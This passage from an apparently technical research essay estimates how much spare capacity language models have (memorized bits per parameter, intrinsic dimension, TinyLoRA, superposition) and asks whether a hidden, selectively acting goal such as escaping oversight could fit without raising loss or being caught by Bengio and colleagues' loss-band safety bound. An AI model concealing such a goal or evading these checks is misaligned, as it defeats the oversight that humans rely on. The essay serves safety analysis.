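The damage from pruning shows no simple trend with model size or training either. Cheng and colleagues found that accounting for parameter count, training tokens and initial loss improved predictions of this damage for mathematics and code in small Pythia models, but not in larger ones. At 6.9 billion parameters, these predictions were off by 0.23 nats for mathematics and 0.19 for code, while a single median curve that left out size and training was off by only 0.05 and 0.07. Across twelve public models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the damage at the same pruning setting differed by two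 orders of magnitude.

### Counting stored bits

Damage tests show which parts a network doesn't need. Researchers measure how much it can store by training it on data whose information content they know exactly.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Based on the number of possible combinations, each biography contains 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They turned the facts into English sentences, trained models on them, and used the loss on the names and facts alone to calculate how many bits each model must have stored.

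Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and never more than 2.3. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold about four million of the training biographies. Depth, width and the exact design of the network made little difference at 1,000 appearances. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

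In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The number of stored bits is therefore the total information in the data minus the model's total log loss in bits.

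As the amount of data grew, storage rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, enough to hold about 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised average storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

These figures depend on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and finds only 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits for each parameter of a low-rank adapter attached to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An adapter adds new weights, so this result does not measure unused capacity in the original ones.

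A model is "full" when gradient descent can't store more in it, even though two bits per parameter is only an eighth of what a 16-bit number can physically hold. A full model can still learn. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, their models memorized individual passages until the data exceeded their storage. After that, the models retained less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model without room for separate passages has to store what they have in common.

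### A trillion-parameter example

Consider a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter mentioned above. Comparing its storage with its training text requires several assumptions:

- The model stores between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, although the models behind those figures had at most half a billion parameters.
- All of its storage is available for facts and passages, with none set aside for grammar or reasoning.
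- No passage appears twice in the training text.
- A good predictor's log loss on this text is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. This is a round number chosen for the example.

The model can then store 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. The part of the text that even a good predictor can't anticipate amounts to 58 trillion bits (20 trillion tokens × 2.9 bits per token), so the model has room for 3% to 6% of it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the case Morris and colleagues mention, would have room for less than 0.1%.

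Most of those 58 trillion bits are not worth storing. They include every writer's arbitrary choices of wording, which don't help to predict anyone else's text. Facts are more useful and take much less space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The trillion-parameter model could hold more than 140 times that amount.

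It is less clear whether the model could hold all the facts in its training text. If a token is three quarters of a word, the text has 15 trillion words. If the text were as dense in facts as Wikipedia and textbooks, at 0.68 bits per word, it would contain about 10 trillion bits, five times what the model can store at 2 bits per parameter. But much of the web repeats the same facts, so the total for distinct facts must be lower. They would all fit if at least four fifths of the 10 trillion bits were repetition.

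Models also store rare facts less efficiently in real training. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with "junk" text, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. Storage of useful facts fell by a factor of 20 for those that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for those that appeared 1,000 times. Adding a special token at the start of each useful passage reduced the factor of 20 to 2, so much of the loss came from the model failing to distinguish useful text from junk rather than from a lack of capacity.

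### Rare facts in the largest models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested knowledge of real facts in 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The 1,400 questions range from common knowledge to extremely obscure facts. Some of the hardest require a model to give the research area of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations, along with one of that person's real works, co-authors or affiliations.

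The share of correct answers rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and size explained 91% of the variation between models. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer the hardest questions about researchers. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size. Smaller models have caught up with larger predecessors on many reasoning tests, and at that pace accuracy on these questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

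Li interprets this as a limit on storage. Better training methods improve reasoning, but an arbitrary date or name takes up a certain number of bits however good the method is. Another possible explanation is that the obscure facts appeared too rarely in the training text for the models to learn them. Li cites earlier work in which a 7-billion-parameter model acquired facts more effectively than a 1-billion-parameter one, so larger models could do better on these questions even if none of the models were full. The lack of progress over time supports the storage explanation, because developers now train models of a given size on more text, but the extra text may not mention obscure facts any more often. The largest open models probably have no room left for rare facts, though this has not been proven.

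Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of many blocks, called "experts", process each token. These models therefore have many more parameters in total than are active for any one token. Among such models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual accuracy and active parameters 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li found a compatible result in controlled experiments. Their models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters on each token, but ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much information per parameter.

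A model's capacity to store facts thus depends mainly on its total size, while the computation available for each token depends on the part of the model that is active. Many of the parameters that implement a hidden goal could be in experts that rarely run. But if the goal requires checking every token for an opportunity, the parameters that do the checking must be in the components that process every token, or be duplicated across many experts.

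These studies leave closed frontier models largely unmeasured. Gupta, Kumar, Catalan-Tatjer, Cheng and their colleagues needed access to the weights, so they worked with open models or trained their own. Li asked closed models the questions, but only to estimate their size from their accuracy, with an error of about a factor of three in either direction. That method assumes that closed models store facts as efficiently as open ones, so it can't show whether they are fuller than open ones.

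### Redundant on average, full for rare facts

A model can tolerate heavy pruning or rounding and still have no room for another rare fact, because average loss weights each fact by how often it matters. Rounding to 4 bits raised the loss only slightly in the small Pythia models that Cheng and colleagues studied. In models that Allen-Zhu and Li had filled with biographies, it cut storage from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, although rounding to 8 bits did no harm. The models and rounding methods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a small change in average loss is compatible with losing many stored facts.

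In the trillion-parameter example, a single fact can have very little effect on the average loss. Suppose the fact carries 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, and appears 100 times in the 20 trillion training tokens. Storing it lowers the average loss by 6.9 × 100 / (2 × 10¹³), or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token. At 1 bit per parameter, a billion such facts would take up about 10 billion parameters, or 1% of the model, and removing them all would raise the average loss by about 0.035 nats per token.

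Suppose goal machinery takes 10 million parameters from the least useful facts. The model forgets a million of those facts, and its loss rises by about 0.000035 nats per token. That increase is far below the 0.002-nat standard error of a test on a million tokens, but it adds up to about 700 million nats over the whole training run.

This calculation covers only storage. It assumes that the network loses its least useful facts first and that the new machinery does not disturb the rest. Pursuing a goal also requires computation when a suitable input arrives, and the number of bits a model can memorize does not measure its spare computation.

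## Intrinsic dimension and flat directions

Besides measuring how much a network can store, researchers have counted how many independent adjustments to its weights a task requires. The counts can be very low. In 2026, one team considerably improved a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics by training just 13 numbers. Such counts measure the adjustments needed to select a behaviour that the network can nearly produce already. Building the same behaviour from nothing takes far more, so a low count does not show that a goal needs almost no room. Low counts also imply that the weights can move in many directions with little effect on performance. Those directions are a weak point in a 2026 argument that dangerous predictors are extremely rare.

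### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced intrinsic dimension with a toy problem that has 1,000 weights. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which the weights can move from any solution without breaking a condition. These are flat directions, along which the loss barely changes or, as here, doesn't change at all. The intrinsic dimension of the problem is the remaining 10.

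Nobody can calculate this number directly for a real network, so Li and colleagues measured it by restricting training. They froze the random starting weights θ₀ and generated a fixed random matrix *P*, with one row for each of the network's *D* weights and a much smaller number *d* of columns. Training then adjusted only a short vector *z* of *d* numbers, which started at zero:

θ = θ₀ + *Pz*

Each number in *z* moves all the weights along one random direction. Li and colleagues repeated the training with longer and longer vectors until the network reached 90% of a normally trained network's performance. The method works because a random subspace is likely to meet the set of solutions once it has enough dimensions. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random plane almost always crosses a given line, while a random line almost always misses it.

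| Task | Weights in the network | Trained numbers needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits | 199,210 | 750 |
| The video game Pong | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Handwritten digits with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

Across 20 networks that classified digits, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Almost every added weight therefore added a flat direction. The result was very different for random labels, which a network can only memorize. The 50,000 labels required 3.8 trained numbers each. A language model has to learn a huge number of arbitrary facts as well as general patterns, so the result for correctly labeled digits is a poor guide to how many flat directions such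 a model has.

All 199,210 weights in the digit network take part in the computation, including the random values that training never chose, so the 750 trained numbers do not mean that the other 99.6% of the network is idle. The 90% threshold is also lenient. If the fully trained network is 98% accurate, a network trained with fewer numbers would pass at about 88%, with about six times as many errors. Li and colleagues chose the threshold because the dimension needed to match full performance varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of weights.

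*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that the measured intrinsic dimension also depends on the method, including the tolerance and the optimizer. In the same experiments, pruned networks whose remaining weights were trained further often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable weights than random subspaces needed.

### Starting from a trained language model

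*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the same method to models already trained on large amounts of text. The frozen θ₀ now contained everything the model had learned, and *z* described only the change needed for a new task.

For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, 207 numbers were enough to reach 90% of full performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 were enough for judging whether two questions do. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the second. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing is right half the time and the 90% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds.

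Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller version of RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, although the model never saw those tasks during training. Across a range of existing models, larger ones also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the model. On this reading, RoBERTa-Large needs less than a kilobyte of instructions to judge paraphrases because it already represents most of what the task requires. A low intrinsic dimension therefore reflects how much the model knows and is weak evidence of how much spare capacity it has.

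### Low-rank adapters

Engineers now often adapt language models with low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA. The original weight matrix *W* stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank *r* has a 4,096 × *r* matrix *B* and an *r* × 4,096 matrix *A*, which together contain 8,192 × *r* numbers. At rank 8 that is 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as in *W*.

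At rank 1, *A* calculates a single weighted sum of the incoming activations, and *B* adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that sum. The adapter therefore detects one direction in its input and writes another to its output. After training, engineers can permanently add *BA* to *W* without making the network larger.

Even at rank 1, adapting every matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model takes about 3 million trained numbers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that needs far fewer. It first decomposes each frozen matrix to find the few directions along which the matrix acts most strongly. The adapter can only recombine these directions, using a weighted sum of fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the weights in that sum, and many parts of the network can share them. In the extreme case,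 a single trained number controls the change to the whole network.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues trained their adapters with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions.

| Numbers trained | Average score (%) |
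|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 55.2 |

Training thirteen numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from training the whole model, and training 196 gave 87%. The result depends on the starting model. In a sister model specialized for mathematics, training 196 numbers gave only 29% of the improvement.

In the best-known result, training 13 parameters gave 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. It is uncertain how much the training improved accuracy, because Morris and colleagues give the model's accuracy before this training as 76% in one place and 88% in another.

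The training method also matters. When the model instead learned to predict the text of worked solutions, it scored only 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. Reinforcement learning with 120 numbers reached 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that predicting a solution forces the model to absorb its exact wording, most of which has nothing to do with solving the problem. A reward for a right answer carries at most one bit of information, all of it about success. The 13-number result shows how small a sufficient change can be, but a pure predictor trains on text without such rewards, so the result doesn't show that a predictor's own training would find such a change.

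### Selecting a behaviour and building one

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Neither a method for solving mathematics problems nor the answers to the 7,500 training problems would fit in that space, so the ability must come almost entirely from the network that the 13 numbers modify. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to turn this size limit into mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems. By a standard bound, if a 208-bit change succeeds on the 7,500 training problems, its success rate on new problems of the same kind will, with 95% confidence, be at most about 10 percentage points lower.

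*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines this more directly by keeping only the rank-1 part of the weight change that reinforcement learning produced. This part mainly alters the choice of a small number of critical tokens. The researchers also gave the original model the opening tokens of the changed model's reasoning and let it continue. They conclude that the rank-1 change activates lines of reasoning that the original model could already follow. Morris and colleagues raise the related possibility that Qwen models saw similar problems in their original training.

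When the network does not already contain the information, the number of trained numbers needed rises with the amount to be learned. Random labels required 3.8 trained numbers each, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that adapters store only a few bits per parameter. A small adapter can select among things the network already contains, but it can't add a large body of new knowledge.

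The number of bits needed to add goal machinery therefore depends on how much of it the predictor already has. Turning on machinery that it already uses to predict people might take very few bits. A planning method that no writer in the data uses would have to be built, and the results on small adapters give no reason to think that would also take few bits.

A selective goal depends most on the machinery for recognizing rare opportunities. The mathematics experiments also don't measure how much capacity this machinery needs, because they change how the model handles every problem. Experiments with adapters that install a misaligned disposition come closer. The mathematics experiments measure accuracy on mathematics problems, which can't be used to estimate the rise in log loss on ordinary text.

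### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning does not by itself give the number of flat directions in the full model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) notes that the relation between this intrinsic dimension and the full model's effective dimension is unclear. The paper uses a different measure, the learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

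The learning coefficient measures how quickly good solutions become scarce as the standard rises. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a trained network whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. For small ε, and leaving aside a slowly changing logarithmic factor,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ

where *c* is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. Three simple losses with two weights show how it works. In each case the weights stay within fixed limits, and the tolerance ε falls by a factor of 10,000.

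| Excess loss | Low-loss region | λ | Remaining share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | disc | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| *w*₁² | strip | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| *w*₁⁴ | wider strip | 1/4 | 1/10 |

The second and third losses both have one flat direction, since *w*₂ has no effect. They therefore have the same number of flat directions, but the learning coefficient λ also reflects the much flatter floor of the third valley. A model with *d* weights and no flat directions has λ = *d*/2, and neural networks have a lower λ than this.

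A larger low-loss region also makes a network easier to compress, because the weights need less precision to stay inside it. Specifying them closely enough to keep the loss within a tolerance ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits in total, so halving ε adds about λ bits.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this relation on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats, and compared the result with an estimate of the learning coefficient. They estimated the coefficient by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. Models with a higher estimated coefficient needed finer rounding. Over a large part of training, a straight line explained 98% of the variation.

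This supports using the learning coefficient as a measure of compressibility, but the test has limits. Both quantities rose during training, so some of the correlation may reflect that shared trend. The theory describes very small tolerances, while 0.5 nats is a large loss. Urdshals and colleagues add that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large language models.

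Even an exact learning coefficient would not reveal an extra function. The coefficient depends only on the loss, so it would be the same whether a group of weights did nothing or carried out a hidden computation that didn't affect the loss.

### The loss-band bound

Bengio and colleagues use a similar idea of volume in their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor. They argue that very few predictors with a given loss are dangerous. Unlike the 2025 claim that hidden agendas reduce precision, this argument can hold even if a hidden goal doesn't increase the loss, because it compares predictors with about the same loss.

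The argument concerns a specific harm that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. The predictor also acts as its own guardrail. It estimates how much each answer would raise the odds of the harm, and the system withholds answers when this estimate is too high. To cause the harm, a predictor usually has to underestimate the risk many times in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail raises the odds of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer.

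They then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, each containing those whose training loss falls within a narrow range. The basic result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If *R* were 10⁻¹² and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The result follows by simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small.

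A more detailed version gives the probability that a trained predictor in a particular band is dangerous:

probability ≤ exp(*K*_train + *K*_init + ln *N* − *d*Ψ)

- *d*Ψ is the sparsity of dangerous predictors. *d* is roughly the number of different questions that the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns of error become rare as *d* grows.
- *N* is the number of different patterns of error that could produce the harm.
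- *K*_init corrects for the starting weights, which may favour dangerous patterns more than a neutral choice among predictors would. It can also be negative. If untrained predictors start with probabilities near one half, for example, they are unlikely to dismiss a serious risk.
- *K*_train measures how much training could concentrate on dangerous predictors by accident, through gradients, curvature or other quantities that the optimizer responds to.

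Bengio and colleagues expect ln *N* and *K*_train to grow with the number of errors that the harm requires, which is far smaller than *d*, so the sparsity term would dominate.

Their simplest case shows how strong the effect could be. A predictor answers a million questions, and its errors are equally likely to point in any direction in a million-dimensional space. The harm depends on 100 of the questions, and the predictor is dangerous if at least 1% of its total squared error falls on them. On average, only 0.01% does. Under the formula for this case, the probability of reaching 1% is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

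### When harmful errors are cheap

Bengio and colleagues warn that this sparsity can collapse if the harmful errors lie along flat directions that take up much of the band's volume. In the example, suppose the loss is 100 times less sensitive to errors on the 100 harmful questions than to other errors. Predictors with the same loss can then make errors ten times as large on those questions. The questions now account for about 1% of the squared error on average, and nearly half the predictors in the band count as dangerous.

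This problem is especially likely for a goal that affects behavior only when rare opportunities arise, because errors in rare situations add little to the average loss. Among a million kinds of question, those that come up 100 times less often than the rest would produce the flatness in the example. Training only on ordinary text sets no minimum weight for safety-relevant questions. The design of Bengio and colleagues requires one, which partly addresses the problem, but the minimum applies to the whole group, so individual questions within it could still receive very little weight.

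Spare capacity contributes less to the problem than the word "flat" suggests, because a direction in weight space can be flat for two reasons. The first is that moving along it leaves every prediction the same. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output. Changes like this cannot make a predictor harmful, however many there are. The second is that moving along it changes predictions only on inputs that are rare in the training data or absent from it. A goal that acts selectively has to use changes of this second kind. Pruning results, intrinsic dimension and the learning coefficient mostly don't distinguish the two kinds, so a high count of flat directions doesn't show how many could carry a goal.

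Flatness also does not arrange errors into a plan. Suppose a goal needs 1,000 bits of specific settings in weights that are otherwise free. A random setting would match with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about *e*⁻⁶⁹³. Spare capacity makes such a goal possible, but even if it offered a million different places for these settings, the exponent would rise only from −693 to about −679, and the goal would still be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

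The predictor's existing knowledge could make a larger difference. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity of dangerous predictors with a chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 misjudged turns each. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. In a neural network, one mechanism could cause all the errors, so they could be far from independent. The relevant quantity would then be the amount of information needed to specify that mechanism.

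If turning on a goal took 208 bits, the size of the 13-number change, a random setting would match with probability about 10⁻⁶³. This is still negligible, but training would have to favour such a predictor by a factor of only about *e*¹⁴⁴ to make it likely, compared with *e*⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰ for the independent errors. The 208-bit figure comes from training on mathematics and may be far too low for a goal with a complex condition for acting. The direction of the effect is better supported, since larger and better-trained models need smaller changes to take on new tasks.

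Nobody has measured the terms of the bound for a real predictor. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks independently and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it, because a search could easily miss a goal that affects behavior only in rare situations.

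## Storing more features than dimensions, and the interference this causes

A hidden goal takes up space in a network's activations as well as in its weights. The goal and the condition for acting on it have to be represented as features, which are directions in a layer's activations. A layer 10,000 numbers wide has only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, but networks represent more features than this by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A layer can therefore always represent one more feature, with some interference with the others. The amount of interference depends mainly on how often the new feature is active. The parts of a goal that are inactive on almost every input cause almost no average error, so most of the interference would come from whatever checks each input for an opportunity to act on the goal.

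### A toy model with three outcomes

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to study when features come to share dimensions. Its input is a list *x* of features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses this list into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, and the network then tries to reconstruct the original:

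*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. Training minimizes the squared errors, each multiplied by a fixed importance *I*:

L = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Each feature gets its own dimension, a share of a dimension, or no representation. If the features are active most of the time, the network represents the *m* most important ones and ignores the rest, which is the best a network without the ReLU can ever do. As features become rarer, the network stores more of them in shared dimensions, starting with the less important ones.

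Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze a version of the smallest case, two features in one dimension, in which each feature independently equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The network can reserve the dimension for one feature and always guess zero for the other, which gives an average squared error of *p*. It can also store one feature as +1 and the other as −1, so that the sign shows which is active. This fails only when both are active, which happens with probability *p*². The two values then cancel and the network outputs zero for both features, a squared error of 2, so the average error is 2*p*². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half.

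The errors in the table are for two equally important features. If the second feature is *V* times as important as the first, ignoring it gives an error of *Vp*, ignoring the first gives *p*, and sharing the dimension gives (1 + *V*)*p*². Sharing is best when *V* lies between *p*/(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)/*p*. Below this range the network should represent only the first feature, and above it only the second.

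| Probability *p* | Error if one feature is ignored | Error if they share | Relative importance for which sharing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.43 to 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.11 to 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 to 99 |

Rarity also reduces the space a feature itself gets. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in a plane, where they formed a regular pentagon. When one feature became rarer than the rest, the others moved closer to it. When it became rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs.

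A feature that serves only an extra function has no importance for prediction, so this toy network would never learn to represent it. The network therefore gives no reason to expect that training would create such a feature. It is more useful for working out how much the feature would disturb prediction if it existed.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network represents three features as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is then −½. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of *h* with that feature's vector and applying the ReLU.

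- If only the first feature is active, with strength *t*, the dot products are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The ReLU removes the two negative numbers, and the reconstruction is exact.
- If the first two are active with strength *t*, the dot products are *t*/2, *t*/2 and −*t*. The network identifies the right features but reports them at half strength.
- If all three are active with strength *t*, the directions cancel and *h* is zero, exactly as it is when nothing is active. No method of reading *h* can tell these two inputs apart.

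Three features can share two dimensions without error as long as no two are active together. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, while features that often occurred together tended to lie at right angles if there was room. Training thus placed the overlaps where they caused the least error.

### How features divide up the width

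Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the share of a dimension that each feature gets. If *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, its capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has ½. In the 120-degree example, each feature has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔, and the three add up to 2, the dimension of the plane. In general, the capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its width.

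The formula measures how much a feature shares space with other features, not how strongly it is represented. A direction with a length of 0.000001 still scores 1 if it is at right angles to all the others, so *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recommends checking the length separately. The formula also doesn't account for how often a feature is active.

Because total capacity is limited, the best allocation is one where a little more capacity for any of the features that share dimensions would reduce the loss at the same rate, λ. A feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss faster than λ when it already has nearly all of one, and it gets nothing if even the first small amount would reduce the loss more slowly than λ. In this model, λ is also the rate at which the loss rises as width is taken away from prediction, so taking away a hundredth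 of a dimension raises the loss by about λ/100.

Scherlis and colleagues solved the allocation exactly for a small network that squares its activations. In that network, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis *k* is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A feature with importance *v* then shares if

2λ/(*k* − 1) < *v* < λ

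Suppose a feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a fixed positive or negative value with equal probability. Then *k* is one divided by the probability that the feature is active. If such features are active a fifth of the time, the most important of those that share dimensions is only twice as important as the least important. If they are active once in a thousand inputs, it is about 500 times as important. The exact threshold is specific to this network, but Elhage and colleagues found the same general pattern in theirs.

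### The overlap added by one more feature

The total overlap in a layer has a floor that depends only on two counts. For *d* feature directions of length one in *m* dimensions, with *d* larger than *m*,

Σ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)² ≥ *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*

where the sum covers all pairs of different features and counts each pair in both orders. To derive this, arrange all the dot products in a *d* × *d* matrix, with ones on the diagonal. At most *m* of its eigenvalues are not zero, and they add up to *d*, so their squares add up to at least *d*²/*m*. That sum equals the sum of all the squared dot products, and subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal leaves the floor. The 120-degree arrangement reaches it exactly, since six ordered pairs with a squared overlap of ¼ give 1.5, and so does 3 × 1/2.

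Consider a layer with 10,000 dimensions and 100,000 features. The floor is 900,000, and adding one feature raises it by

(2*d* + 1 − *m*)/*m* ≈ 19

or about 0.002%. If the existing directions are already at the floor, they are spread so evenly that a new one adds the same overlap wherever it points. The total rises by 2*d*/*m*, or 20, and rearranging all 100,001 directions would save only about 1. The new direction's typical overlap with each existing feature is about 0.01.

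These figures describe geometry, and converting them to reading errors requires further assumptions. The floor, which applies to directions of length one, bounds the reading error only if the network reads each feature along its own direction with no ReLU (a tied linear readout) and the features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable. Under those conditions, if each feature has variance σ², the total squared error is at least 900,000σ², and adding one more feature raises that minimum by 19σ². Leaving that feature out and always guessing its average would add only σ² to the error.

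A linear readout can do better by reading along other directions. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout has a total error of (*d* − *m*)σ², or 90,000σ² in this example. In an evenly spread layer, it achieves this by shrinking every reading to a tenth of its true strength, and adding a feature still increases the total error by σ², as much as ignoring it would. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that if the readout has to report every feature at full strength, the original floor on squared overlaps applies whichever directions it reads along. Superposition is worthwhile only when features are rarely active and a nonlinearity such as a ReLU filters out the small errors.

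### Dormant features and constant checks

Two overlapping directions cause no interference while the features they represent are inactive. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the toy model with 10,000 features and derived an approximate formula for the interference that a reading picks up. If *E* features are active with strength 1, its variance is

*E* (*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))

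In the layer with 100,000 features and 10,000 dimensions, 100 active features give a variance of 0.009, or a typical error of about 0.095. An extra feature that is active on every token raises this variance by 1%. If the extra feature is active on one token in a million, the average increase is one part in 100 million.

The width that a layer needs also depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. Guo and colleagues found that the width at which their network starts to represent every feature grows roughly as *E* log(*d*/*E*), where *E* is the number of active features and *d* is the total. With 100 active features out of 100,000, doubling the total raises this quantity by 10%, while doubling the number of active features raises it by 80%. Once every feature is represented, the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.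 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, because most possible collisions never happen.

A selective goal has parts of both kinds. The machinery for choosing outputs can stay inactive until an opportunity arises, but the check for that opportunity has to run on every input. Suppose the machinery has 1,000 features, each active on one token in a billion, while the check keeps 10 features active on every token. On average, the machinery adds one millionth of an active feature per token and the check adds ten. In the example layer, the check would raise the variance from interference by 10%, although it has a hundredth as many features as the machinery.

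The check could cause less interference if it worked in stages. Every token passes through the check's weights, but the features it computes can stay at zero unless the input looks promising. A first stage might respond to one uncommon sign, such as text from a computer's command line, and later stages would activate only after it did. This would not help much if the opportunity were an unusual combination of common circumstances, because the early stages would be active much of the time.

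Interference also affects the check itself, because the reading for "opportunity" picks up noise from all the active features even when no opportunity is present. Suppose the goal switches on when this reading exceeds half its full strength. If the noise follows a bell curve, as Guo and colleagues assume, 100 active features would cause a false alarm on about 7 tokens in 100 million, and 200 would cause one on about 1 in 10,000. At the higher rate, if each false alarm raised the loss on its token by 5 nats, the average loss would rise by about 0.0005 nats per token, which training could act to reduce.

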